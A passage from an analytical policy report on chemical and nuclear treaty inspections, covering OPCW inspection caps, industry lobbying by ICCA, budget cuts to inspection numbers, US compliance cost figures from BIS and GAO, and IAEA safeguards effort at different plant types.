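The number of visits fell because the IAEA knew more about the country as a whole and could come less often. The ceiling negotiated in 1970 was not the cause, since visits were already well below it. In return for the reduction, operators and their governments made wider declarations and gave inspectors wider access, and sites must also be ready all year for random visits. An operator who wants fewer inspections may therefore gain more from disclosure than from a lower cap.

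### The chemical treaty's caps

The negotiators of the CWC took a different approach and counted visits and hours, which are closer to what a company experiences.

| Category | Visits to one site per year | Length of a visit | Limit for the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No fixed number, depends on risk | No fixed limit | None |
| Schedule 2 | At most 2 | At most 96 hours | None |
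| Schedule 3 | At most 2 | At most 24 hours | Shared with OCPFs |
| OCPF | At most 2 | At most 24 hours | Shared with Schedule 3 |

The time limits exclude the briefings before and after the inspection, and the inspectors and the host government can agree to a longer inspection. A 24-hour inspection can therefore occupy a plant's staff for two or three days. Challenge inspections do not count toward any of these limits.

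A country's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs share a limit of three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared in the two categories, with a maximum of 20. A small country with 40 such sites would have a limit of 3 + 2, or 5 inspections a year, which is one for every eight sites. A large country with 1,000 sites would have a limit of 53, but the maximum reduces this to 20, or one for every fifty sites. If inspectors used the full allowance in both, a plant in the small country would be about six times as likely to be inspected.

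A country reaches the maximum of 20 inspections a year when it declares 340 sites. After that, every new site it declares lowers the chance of inspection for all the others. This rule would have protected Johnson's company well. The government expected the country to have about 1,800 such sites, so 20 visits a year would have reached each one about once in 90 years.

The cap on hours also has an effect. For 2024, the OPCW (2023) budgeted 1,353 inspector-days for 130 OCPF inspections, or about 10 each, and 1,055 for 49 Schedule 2 inspections, or about 22 each. These figures probably include travel and other work away from the site, because a team of three could not spend ten inspector-days on a 24-hour visit. They still suggest that an OCPF inspection takes about half as much of the inspectors' time as a Schedule 2 inspection.

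### Which plants should get the visits

The treaty caps the number of visits, but the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, chooses the sites. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the choice is partly random. The Secretariat must also weigh an equitable geographical distribution of inspections against what it knows about each site. After the treaty entered into force, much of the industry's lobbying was about how to apply these criteria.

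The main lobby was the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a federation that includes the American Chemistry Council, the CMA's successor. ICCA has stated its position at the review conferences that the treaty's members hold about every five years.

#### 2008: choose by risk and spread the visits

ICCA's *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, prepared in June 2007 for the second review conference in 2008, accepts inspections of OCPFs, which had begun in 2000. ICCA even saw an advantage in these inspections, because they would spread the burden. Plants that make scheduled chemicals are concentrated in the largest producing countries, while many more countries have OCPFs.

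ICCA asked the OPCW to choose sites according to risk and to send inspectors who understood the industry. It expected large investments in China and the Middle East to create more sites that needed monitoring. It also wanted inspections distributed fairly among countries. As in 1991, this would shift part of the burden to foreign competitors.

ICCA insisted that routine inspections were meant to build confidence and that industry had never understood them as a means of detecting violations. It said a government that suspected cheating should request a challenge inspection instead. On this view, there was no reason to make routine inspections more intensive.

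This argument is weaker than it looks. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so civil plants get only routine inspections. These can build confidence only if they have some chance of finding a violation.

The paper included other complaints about the work the treaty created. Countries applied different rules for mixtures. The concentration that triggered a duty to report ranged from 0 to 80 percent, so a company operating in several countries had to learn several systems. Some plants were in industrial parks, where a site manager provided services to several unrelated companies and might have no power to let inspectors into all their buildings. ICCA also pointed out that more than half of the member states had not yet passed the laws they needed, and that some plants remained undeclared.

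The Secretariat and some governments wanted more attention to OCPFs. Many of these plants make chemicals in batches, and a state could adapt their equipment to make weapon ingredients more quickly than it could adapt a large plant built for a single product. Because they do not make scheduled chemicals, their declarations reveal little about what they could do. There are also about 4,000 OCPFs open to inspection worldwide, so visiting them all at the 2018 and 2019 rate of 169 a year would take about 24 years.

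#### 2018: do not rank the plants

The same concern led governments to discuss whether the OPCW should collect more information about OCPFs and concentrate on the most relevant ones. An inspector learns little about weapons risk by visiting a plant that makes only urea, for example. Concentrating on the most relevant plants seems to fit ICCA's earlier request that sites be selected by risk.

At the fourth review conference, ICCA rejected ranking plants by how easily they could be converted to make chemical weapons. Speaking for ICCA, van Sloten (2018), in *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, argued that a state with the political will, knowledge and resources needed to make such weapons could convert any plant or build a new one. He concluded that there were no objective criteria for how easily a plant could be converted, and that no site was "inherently more relevant than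 another". Asking companies for more data to rank their plants, he said, would only complicate declarations that were already difficult.

Van Sloten also conceded that some sites might be better suited to weapons production from an engineering point of view. This undermines much of the argument, because a state could convert a suitable plant faster and with fewer visible changes, and a ranking would be meant to measure this. His objection to the paperwork is more convincing, because every OCPF would have to supply the extra data but only a few would be inspected in any given year.

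The position also fits poorly with ICCA's 2007 paper. If no site is more relevant than another, it is hard to see how the OPCW could choose among OCPFs by risk. ICCA resisted new work for its members in both years, which may reconcile the two positions. It may have wanted the OPCW to use the information it already had, and may have opposed the ranking because companies would have to report more.

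Van Sloten said that after more than 3,600 inspections the system had largely proved effective and efficient, and that governments should change it only if this reduced "complexity, time or effort". He worried that proposals to cover mixtures and chemicals made by biological processes such as fermentation could add thousands of facilities. He also thought that undeclared plants deserved special attention, because inspectors verify only what a company has declared.

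Industry's best argument against more routine inspections is probably that a visit to a declared plant can't reveal a secret one somewhere else, and a state planning to make weapons would have good reasons to avoid a site open to inspection. But it doesn't follow that declared plants need fewer visits. If inspectors stopped coming, a declared plant would become a more attractive place to cheat, since it already has the equipment, the staff and a legitimate reason to buy chemicals.

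#### 2023: stop returning to well-run plants

By the fifth review conference, ICCA had shifted its argument from the kind of site to the site's history. ICCA (2023) said that the selection system led to too many repeated inspections at facilities that had performed well, and that the OPCW should favor inspections in countries that had not hosted one for a long time. It said this would help companies and national authorities manage their declarations and inspections.

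ICCA did not say how many plants had received repeat visits or how often. The treaty's formula could produce some of them. It allows a country three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its total number of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. A country with only 10 such sites can therefore receive three inspections a year, or about one per site every three years. Repeat visits are also normal at Schedule 2 sites, of which there are far fewer. At the British average of one visit every three to four years, even a plant with a perfect record would get about three visits in a decade.

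Giving preference to countries that have gone a long time without an inspection would make the burden fairer, and it is consistent with the treaty's geographical criterion. Skipping plants because they have good records would be riskier. A clean inspection shows only that a plant complied at the time, and van Sloten had argued that a determined state could convert any plant. If a few good inspections exempted a plant, its operator would also know when inspectors were least likely to come. The OPCW could reduce this problem by making repeat visits less likely but still possible.

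In both 2018 and 2023, ICCA also complained that exporting and importing countries often report different amounts when a scheduled chemical crosses a border. Van Sloten blamed the differences on varying national rules rather than on negligence or false declarations by companies. In 2023 ICCA suggested that digital records following each chemical through the supply chain could help. It mentioned a blockchain project that companies had been testing since 2022, run by the Stimson Center, an American research institute.

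### From 241 inspections a year to 200

The OPCW calls its visits to civil industry Article VI inspections, after the treaty article on peaceful activities. Before the pandemic it carried out 241 a year. Its budget for 2024 and 2025 confirms the reported cut to 200 and breaks the number down by type of plant.

| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
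| 2018 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2019 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2020 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| 2021 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 80 |
| 2022 | 11 | 49 | 10 | 110 | 180 |
| 2023 (planned) | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2024 (planned) | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2025 (planned) | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2026 (approved) | | | | | 210 |
| 2027 (approved) | | | | | 241 |

The total for 2022 is uncertain, because OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias gave 160 in his introduction to the budget, while a table in the same budget lists 180. The OPCW seems to have come close to its target for 2024. It reported to its members that it had completed 175 inspections by the end of October and expected to finish the other 25 by the end of the year (OPCW, 2024).

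The cut affected companies unevenly. Compared with 2019, the 2024 plan had 39 fewer inspections of OCPFs and 9 fewer of Schedule 3 sites, but 7 more of Schedule 2 sites and the same number of Schedule 1 sites. A producer of unlisted organic chemicals therefore became about a quarter less likely to be inspected. At 130 inspections a year, inspectors would take about 31 years to visit 4,000 OCPFs.

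When governments approved the lower number in 2023, they called it temporary and expected to return to 241 inspections in 2026. The OPCW's budget decision (2025) instead provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

India objected to the delay. In its *Draft Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026-2027*, a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, India regretted the lower number of inspections and said the budget could pay for 241 without growing in nominal terms. It repeated the case to the full membership in November. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India said governments should not treat a return to 241 as an increase, because it would restore the earlier level. India also suggested using money left over from 2024 if the 2027 budget ran short.

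Britain took the same side in March 2026, when the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* presented 241 industry inspections as part of giving the organization enough resources to do its job. Chemical companies in both countries would host some of the additional inspections, so the two governments evidently did not consider the extra burden a reason to oppose them.

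### Lobbying, budgets or the pandemic

The pandemic clearly caused the first drop. Inspectors could not travel normally in 2020 and 2021, and inspections fell by two-thirds. No other explanation fits such a sudden fall across almost every type of plant, or the partial recovery in 2022.

The pandemic explains the later numbers less well. The OPCW's plan for 2024 and 2025 acknowledged that governments had lifted their pandemic restrictions, but it still kept the target at 200. Arias described a gradual return to normal "as conditions allow", and by then the main conditions he discussed were financial. Dutch prices had risen by 11.6 percent in 2022, while the OPCW, which is based in The Hague, had allowed for cost increases of only 1.3 percent. It had been leaving posts vacant and holding back other spending to stay within its budget.

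Inspections were only a small part of this problem. Based on the budget's estimates of travel, interpretation and other direct costs for each type of inspection, the change in the mix of visits since 2019 saved about €540,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of the €80.5 million budget for 2024. This excludes inspectors' salaries, so the real saving could be larger if the OPCW employed fewer inspectors. But governments also used €4.6 million of unspent money from 2021 to limit the increase in their contributions for 2024, and a fraction of that sum could have paid for the missing visits.

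The same was true for 2026. Another 31 inspections of OCPFs would have cost about €400,000 at the 2024 rates. Governments put €1.75 million left over from 2023 into a fund for cybersecurity and building protection, which the OPCW considered urgent after demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters in 2021. Money therefore explains the lower numbers mainly in that governments had other priorities for it. India made a similar point when it asked the OPCW to look for savings in administration.

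Industry had the opportunity to press for fewer visits. Since 2015, ICCA and the OPCW have had a joint committee of senior officials and a working group of technical staff. In June 2018, the working group discussed how to make industry inspections more efficient, according to the OPCW's *Engaging the Chemical Industry Associations* (2018). That October, ICCA presented its position paper to the Industry Cluster, the group in which governments discuss inspections of industry.

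ICCA's access continued while governments were considering the cut. According to the OPCW's *Engaging the Chemical Industry Associations* (2023), ICCA answered governments' questions in November 2022 and circulated a paper on verification before the 2023 review conference. Its representatives then observed three meetings between June and September 2023 at which governments reviewed the whole system of industry inspections. The budget for 2024 and 2025 followed in November.

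The cut does not match ICCA's requests very well, though. In public statements in 2007, 2018 and 2023, ICCA asked for a different choice of sites, no added intensity and less paperwork, but not for fewer inspections overall. Its 2023 complaint about repeat visits came in May, three years after the number of inspections had collapsed. The cut also did little for plants that already saw inspectors regularly. Schedule 2 sites, where repeat visits are most common, got more inspections than before, while the reduction fell mostly on OCPFs, which could go decades without a visit.

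Lobbying could still have made governments less eager to restore the old number of inspections, since national associations can talk privately to their own ministries without leaving a trace in an OPCW budget. But if industry pressure had been the main cause of the cut, governments probably would not have described it as temporary and then approved a return to 241. Most likely, the pandemic brought the number down and governments were slow to pay for restoring it.

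Companies cannot yet count on either number, because the 2027 budget is preliminary and governments planned to review the OPCW's finances during 2026 before settling it.

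## What declarations and inspections have cost chemical companies

The best figures on what inspections cost companies come from the United States. The law that put the CWC into effect there requires the President to report every year on inspections in the country, including their cost to the government and to American firms. The figures for firms come from the cost reports that inspected companies must send to BIS.

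Companies have reported much lower costs than the department predicted in 1999, just before inspections began. But the reports have gaps, and the department's paperwork filings give two contradictory figures for the same inspections.

### The 1999 forecast

In its *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) estimated that the rules on chemical declarations and inspections would cost American industry about $2.5 million a year. Inspections accounted for $2.17 million of this and declarations for $378,000.

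For declarations, the bureau multiplied the hours each form would take by the number of companies it expected to file.

| Filing | Hours each | Expected filers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 36 | 382 |
| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 62 | 738 |
| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 156 | 390 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals (UDOCs) | 5.3 | 1,911 | 10,128 |
| Schedule 1 notifications | 0.5 | 36 | 18 |
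| Total | | | 11,656 |

The hours came from a field test of the forms with nine companies. Four companies supplied the figure for UDOCs and two the figure for Schedule 3, and the bureau extrapolated the figures for Schedules 1 and 2. The four UDOC companies took an average of 5.3 hours to complete four pages, or about 1.3 hours a page, so the bureau allowed 10.6 hours for the eight pages of the Schedule 1 forms. This assumes that every page takes equally long, although a Schedule 2 site has to check three years of production, processing and consumption, while a UDOC site has to check only one year of production.

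UDOC producers accounted for 87 percent of the hours, so the total depended mostly on the experience of four companies and on the State Department's estimate of how many firms would have to file. The forecast also left out every company that files nothing, so it did not count the long searches Kearns had warned senators about when they were done by firms that found the treaty did not apply to them.

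The inspection figures came from an even smaller sample. Officials held two mock inspections, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a Schedule 2 facility, and averaged the results. An inspection took an average of 576.33 hours of company time, or about 14 weeks of work for one person, including the time to write the cost report afterwards. The average cost was $54,172. The bureau multiplied both averages by the 40 inspections it expected each year.

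To price declarations, the bureau assumed that a company employee cost the same as a mid-level federal official, $27 an hour plus 20 percent for overhead. At that rate, the 576 hours per inspection cost about $18,700, which leaves about $35,500 of the cost of each inspection unexplained. Lawyers, consultants or senior managers could account for the difference, but the bureau gave no breakdown.

The two mock inspections were also of the most demanding kinds. The bureau noted that a Schedule 1 inspection might last five days and a UDOC inspection two, yet it applied the same average to all 40, which probably made the forecast too high. However, the $2.5 million excluded business that companies might lose while their staff dealt with inspectors, which the bureau considered impossible to quantify. It also excluded the storage of records, which the bureau priced separately at $115,552 a year by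 assuming that every filer would rent 1.5 square feet of office space for a filing cabinet.

### The first seven companies

American plants began hosting inspectors in May 2000, and that September a House subcommittee asked how the visits had gone. Governments were then negotiating inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, and drug makers were worried about their secrets, costs and reputations. *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), the General Accounting Office's testimony to the subcommittee, reports that the first seven chemical companies inspected put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000 each.

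GAO could not audit these figures, and the companies counted their costs differently. One included everything it spent on complying with the rules, even its first declaration and a briefing for executives at headquarters. Another included a practice inspection it held before it knew inspectors were coming. Others started counting when the Commerce Department told them about the visit and stopped when the inspectors left. Two counted only labor and travel, while others added conference rooms, photocopying, faxes and deliveries.

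The companies also priced labor in different ways. Some used each employee's actual wage and others a standard hourly rate, and one left out benefits. Two companies set up an accounting code to track the costs. Another thought doing so would waste money because inspections were so rare.

Some of the variation in cost was real. A plant that makes and consumes several covered chemicals has more to prepare than one that uses a single chemical. Two companies hired outside lawyers, and one trained the employees whom inspectors might meet. Only one company stopped production during the inspection, for safety reasons, and it included an estimate of the lost business in its costs.

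The range is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary chemical company would pay. GAO also noted that every plant inspected by then made or used Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. It expected visits to Schedule 3 and UDOC sites to cost less because they are shorter. It expected costs to fall at Schedule 1 facilities as they got used to frequent visits, but not necessarily at plants that inspectors rarely visit.

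#### Secrets and publicity

Company officials told GAO that they had been able to protect their confidential information. One company moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storage room that inspectors would not enter, because the contents might have revealed something about its business. Another covered labels on pipes, and a third covered its procedures manuals. One made sure the control-room screens showed nothing sensitive before it let inspectors in. Some companies wrote summary sheets because their raw production data would have revealed too much.

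The rules also helped protect companies' confidential information. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organization, and the OPCW can waive an inspector's immunity after a serious breach. Commerce and Defense Department staff escorted the inspectors throughout, and an FBI official was on site to guard against espionage.

None of the companies reported bad publicity. Some told their neighbors about the inspection in advance, and one thought hiding it would do more damage. Others kept quiet, including a company whose neighbors had already objected to the plant being near their houses. An industry official described the worst case as a small technical error that led to a headline about a failed chemical weapons inspection.

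These findings are reassuring, but they come from seven companies only a few months after the visits. They are better evidence about publicity than about stolen secrets because, as Bailey warns, theft would be hard to detect.

### What companies have reported since

BIS later published averages for much longer periods. In February 2006, BIS's five-year review put the average cost to an inspected company at about $24,000 after 67 inspections, 55 percent below the 1999 forecast. Later averages come from BIS's requests for the White House's Office of Management and Budget to renew its approval for the chemical forms. These include filings for fiscal 2009 and fiscal 2012, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2016), which covers inspections in fiscal 2015. The newest is a 2025 supporting statement,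 in which BIS does not give the year of the inspections.

| Period | Inspections | Average cost to the company | Average cost to the government of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 forecast | 40 a year | $54,172 | $110,240 |
| May 2000 to February 2006 | 67 in all | About $24,000 | Not given |
| Fiscal 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $24,118 |
| Fiscal 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $20,625 |
| Fiscal 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $15,686 |
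| 2025 filing | 21 | $11,928 | $24,731 |

BIS attributed the early drop partly to good preparation by companies and officials. That may have helped, but the kind of plant inspected also changed. Inspections in 2000 were almost all first visits to Schedule 2 sites. By 2005, 70 percent were at Schedule 3 sites, where visits are much shorter. U.S. private industry also no longer has any declared Schedule 1 production facilities, so the average no longer includes the costliest category.

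Familiarity probably helped too. BIS found that a repeat inspection went faster when a company could easily find the records from the previous one. American officials and inspectors also disagreed several times in the first 18 months about how much of a site the inspectors could see, but they later resolved these disagreements.

BIS gives one average for all types of plant, so we can't tell from the filings how much each of these changes mattered. The averages also don't show how much costs varied between companies. The 14 companies inspected in fiscal 2015 reported $101,055 in total. If one had spent $50,000, the other 13 would have averaged about $3,900.

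The government spends more than twice as much on hosting an inspection as the average company does. This spending covers the host team's salaries and travel, equipment such as laptops, and testing of the inspectors' instruments. In the early years, a host team had six to eight people from the Commerce and Defense Departments, plus the FBI representative required by law. BIS planned to take over the Defense Department's role and remove one or two people from each team. By 2012, it reported that smaller teams had reduced costs. They may also have reduced companies' costs, since companies need to find rooms and guides for fewer people.

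### The 577 hours that nobody updated

BIS also has to estimate in each filing how much time the forms and inspections take. For fiscal 2015 it estimated 12,114 hours, with 4,036 for declarations and other reports and 8,078 for inspections (14 inspections at 577 hours each).

BIS valued this time at $43.52 an hour plus 20 percent for overhead. At that rate, 577 hours cost about $30,100, more than four times the $7,218 that companies reported on average. If both the 577 hours and the $7,218 were right, companies would have paid their staff at most about $12.50 an hour, even if they spent nothing on lawyers, travel or other expenses.

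The 577-hour figure is the 576.33 hours from the two mock inspections before 1999, rounded up. BIS says so in a footnote, but in the main text of the same filing it calls the number an average of the hours companies reported. The footnote must be right, because the number was the same in the filings for fiscal 2009, fiscal 2012 and 2025. The rules also require companies to report only their total cost, so BIS may have no hours to average.

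The dollar figure is the better of the two because it comes from real inspections. At BIS's rate, $7,218 would pay for 138 hours, or about three and a half days' work for five people. That seems plausible for preparing and hosting a short visit to a Schedule 3 or UDOC site but low for a four-day Schedule 2 inspection, particularly if inspectors take samples, as they did once in fiscal 2015. Some companies may have left out managers' time or the work they did before the official notice arrived.

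BIS estimated that the rules cost $632,642 in labor in fiscal 2015. About $422,000 of this was for inspections, roughly four times the $101,055 that companies had reported spending on them.

### The 2025 renewal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought another renewal in March 2025. Its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), lists 725 respondents and 15,815 hours a year, at 10 minutes to 12 hours per response. It lists the annual cost to the public as zero.

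BIS's supporting statement gives the same total of 15,815 hours, made up of 3,698 for declarations and related reports and 12,117 for 21 inspections at 577 hours each. Inspections therefore account for about three-quarters of the total, and each takes far longer than the notice's maximum of 12 hours per response.

The 725 "respondents" are 654 declarations, reports and notices, the 21 inspections, and 50 requests for information that BIS assumed it would make. One company can account for several of them.

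The zero probably covers only spending other than staff time. BIS used to include rent for storing paper records in this category ($65,340 for 2015), but has since dropped it because companies keep their records electronically. A reader who saw only the notice could conclude that inspections cost industry nothing, although companies had reported costs of $250,488.

A more realistic total would use the costs companies reported. At the 2025 wage rate of $56.52 an hour, the average reported cost of $11,928 equals about 211 hours of work. Using that figure instead of 577 hours cuts the total burden from 15,815 hours to about 8,100. At the same rate, declarations cost about $209,000, and declarations and inspections together cost American industry roughly $460,000 a year. This is less than a fifth of the 1999 forecast, even without adjusting for inflation, and about 0.2% of the $200 million that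 critics predicted before ratification.

The average cost of an inspection was 65 percent higher in the 2025 filing than in fiscal 2015, while the wage rate BIS used rose by only 30 percent. Visits may have become more demanding, but with so few inspections, a couple of expensive ones could also explain the increase.

Companies have shown little interest in correcting the estimates. The proposed rules in 1999 drew about 400 comments from 18 respondents, but BIS received no comments on the renewals it sought in 2009, 2012, 2016 and 2025. The lack of comments suggests the burden does not trouble companies much, although they also have little reason to comment on paperwork that a treaty requires.

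### How the government kept the bill down

The time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows for each main form has hardly changed since 1999. Total hours for declarations fell from a forecast of 11,656 to about 4,000, mainly because far fewer companies had to file. The bureau had expected 1,911 companies to declare unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs). According to its 2007 *Supporting Statement*, only 650 plant sites did so for 1999 and 554 for 2005. Since one company can own several sites, the number of companies was probably smaller.

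#### Narrow readings of the thresholds

Where the treaty was open to interpretation, the bureau chose the reading that required the least from companies. In 1999 it gave the example of PFIB, a toxic Schedule 2 gas that a site must declare above 100 kilograms a year.

- A site has three plants, which make 90, 30 and 10 kilograms. The total is 130, but the site does not have to declare anything because no single plant made more than 100.
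- One plant makes 50 kilograms, processes 50 and consumes 50. It does not have to declare anything either, because the threshold applies to each activity separately.
- One plant makes 110 kilograms and processes 50, while its neighbors make 30 and 10. The site declares only the 110 kilograms.

The bureau admitted that a broader reading would arguably have required the first site to declare. It did not know how many companies these interpretations excluded. The interpretations save companies money but weaken verification somewhat, since a site can handle more than the threshold amount without anyone outside the country learning of it.

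#### Mixtures and exempt products

Many companies handle scheduled chemicals only as one ingredient of a product. Congress barred the government from requiring declarations for mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The Bureau of Export Administration first proposed a limit of 10 percent for most Schedule 2 activities and 30 percent for processing. After companies complained that this was complicated, it adopted 30 percent for all Schedule 2 activities. Its *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999), which examined the effect on small firms, cites an OPCW survey that found 30 percent was the most common limit in other countries.

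For Schedule 1 chemicals, companies can ignore unavoidable traces of up to 0.5 percent. Without this rule, a plant with such traces in its waste stream could have faced the strictest inspections. The bureau also exempted oil refinery products and organic chemicals in food, but refused a general exemption for mixtures of unlisted chemicals.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in declarations these exemptions explain. The State Department's estimate of 1,911 may have been too high, and mergers in the chemical industry may have later reduced the number of sites.

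Exemptions also make inspections more frequent for the companies that still have to declare. The treaty allows at most 20 visits a year, shared among about 600 sites instead of the expected 1,800, so each site can expect inspectors about once every 30 years instead of once every 90.

#### Forms and online filing

BIS launched an online filing system in 2004, and 39 percent of facilities used it the following year. It also introduced a one-page form for UDOC producers whose activities had not changed. BIS says online filing has considerably reduced the burden, but its burden estimates for the main forms still come from the pre-1999 test of paper forms, so they omit these savings.

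Shorter forms probably save little time. BIS timed a typist, who finished the one-page form 0.2 hours faster than the full version, so it allows 5.1 hours for the short form and 5.3 for the long one. At that rate, the 129 short forms in the 2025 filing saved American companies about 26 hours in total. Nearly all the work is collecting the production data, which a company has to do whichever form it uses.

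Errors add to this work. BIS found that headquarters staff sometimes filled in declarations from sales figures when the rules asked for what the plant had produced, processed or consumed. The company then had to redo the declaration.

#### Help with preparation

By February 2006 BIS had made 81 site-assistance visits to teach companies about the rules, more than the number of inspections it had hosted. It had also answered 338 requests to determine whether a particular chemical was covered. Answering a request takes some government staff time and could spare a small company the long search that Kearns described.

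A company can ask the Defense Department for help preparing for an inspection, but by law the owner has to repay the cost. The US National Authority, the government's liaison office for the treaty, pays instead for small businesses and for companies that make enough Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals that they must declare them but have nothing to do with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals.

BIS also advises companies on how to define their "plant site". The site can be smaller than the fenced area if different businesses run different parts of a complex. Drawing the boundary carefully can limit where inspectors go, but declaring several sites inside the same fence may lead to more inspections.

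American Schedule 3 sites may also have less paperwork to prepare than British ones, which are told to expect a mass balance. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers spot checks of production logs, maintenance records or utility reports sufficient at the American sites, according to its current guidance, *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

### Production that stops

Lost output could easily cost a chemical company more than everything else in an inspection, and it is the most poorly recorded cost. BIS suggests a breakdown for the cost report but does not require it, so a company does not have to list shutdown losses separately. GAO found in 2000 that the Commerce Department had not explained which costs belonged in the total or how to calculate them. A company that slowed a production line for two days could therefore report the loss, leave it out or never calculate it.

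The totals set an upper limit on any shutdown loss that companies reported. The 14 companies inspected in fiscal 2015 reported $101,055 in total, so none can have included a shutdown that cost more than that. The limit in the 2025 filing is $250,488, the total for 21 inspections. Either expensive shutdowns were rare in those years or companies did not count them. The GAO testimony points to the first explanation, since six of the first seven companies kept their plants running even though they had never hosted inspectors before.

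An inspection can also take up staff time without stopping production. BIS warns in its filings that businesses, particularly small ones, may bear indirect costs, which it calls unquantifiable, when employees deal with inspectors instead of doing profitable work. A large company can usually find someone to cover for the production manager, but at a small batch plant the manager may be the only person who can schedule the next run.

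In 1999, some companies asked for inspections only during business hours. The bureau refused because this limit could make inspections more expensive. At eight hours a day, inspectors would need 12 working days to use the 96 hours allowed at a Schedule 2 site. Evening work means overtime for site staff, but the inspectors leave sooner. BIS decides on the hours case by case and consults the company before it agrees to extend an inspection.

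### Companies outside the United States

Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. In Britain, the office that carries out the treaty deals with about 350 organizations a year to collect information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If each spent between 2.5 and 12 hours, as the American forms assume, the total would be roughly 900 to 4,200 hours a year. The true figure could be quite different, because the hours per organization come from a handful of American companies in the 1990s.

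American companies may also have a lighter burden than companies elsewhere. The bureau said in 1999 that some countries collected much more information from their industries than the treaty required and left officials to decide what to pass on to the OPCW. Countries also set different limits for mixtures, which ICCA complained about. A company with the same products in two countries may have to file a declaration in only one of them, so the American averages probably understate the burden in countries with broader rules.

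## What safeguards cost nuclear operators

A government laboratory estimated in 1979 what IAEA safeguards would cost American nuclear operators each year. Inspections came to only 10 to 14 percent of the total, and the rest was the work of accounting for nuclear material and reporting on it. By contrast, inspections made up most of the cost that American officials forecast for chemical companies in 1999.

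Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material and house the IAEA's equipment all year, whether or not an inspector comes. The amount of work depends heavily on what the plant does with the material.

### Items and bulk material

A power reactor holds its nuclear material as separate items called fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of sealed rods with its own serial number, so staff can count the assemblies and check the numbers against a list. Other plants hold material in bulk. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that reactors burn. A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium into powder, pellets and finally rods. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to recover plutonium. Staff at these bulk plants have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and every measurement carries some error.

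Measurement error matters more in a bigger plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb and calls this a "significant quantity". The agency can't rely on yearly totals alone, so its inspectors follow the plutonium as it moves through the plant.

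Fishbone and Sanborn (1994) quantified these differences in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*. Working at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, they estimated how much inspection a proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons would need. They started from typical IAEA practice at each type of plant, where inspectors check the operator's physical inventory once a year, make shorter interim checks in between, and check flows of material into, out of and through the plant. Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues (1996) kept the same figures in an update with the same title.

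| Plant | Yearly inventory (person-days) | Interim checks | Flow checks | Total per year | Cost of one escort per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | About $4,000 |
| Centrifuge enrichment | 25 | 10 | 44 | 79 | About $36,000 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | About $36,000 |
| Reprocessing | 60 | 275 | 600 | 935 | About $423,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes one employee accompanies each inspector for eight hours, at the $56.52 an hour that BIS uses for chemical companies. The real cost would be higher if staff also moved containers and took samples, and lower if inspectors stayed only an hour or two.

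The reprocessing plant requires 600 inspector-days of flow checks. Assuming it operates for 200 days, three inspectors would be on site whenever it runs, and escorting them would occupy about four full-time employees. The fabrication and centrifuge plants require almost equal amounts of work, but at different times. Three-quarters of the work at the fabrication plant comes with the yearly inventory, while inspectors visit the centrifuge plant about once a month.

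These figures describe practice in the early 1990s, and many reactors now get fewer visits under integrated safeguards. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that ending routine quarterly inspections at light-water reactors has saved several hundred days of inspection. That saving matters to the IAEA, but based on the Brookhaven figures it is only about four inspector-days a year for each reactor.

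An operator's own decisions, such as which fuel to use, also change the amount of inspection. If a light-water reactor keeps fresh fuel containing plutonium, inspectors make interim checks every month, and Fishbone and Sanborn raise the yearly total from 9 days to 19. Inspections continue after a plant closes if nuclear material remains there or the plant could still produce it, even though the plant no longer has sales to pay for them. Fishbone and Sanborn allow 4 days a year for a closed light-water reactor, 16 for a closed centrifuge plant and 30 for a closed reprocessing plant.

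### What American operators expected in 1979

By 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was writing Part 75, the rule that would put the American offer of 1967 into effect for the companies it licensed. The NRC asked Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which the research company Battelle ran for the government, to estimate how much the rule would add to licensees' costs.

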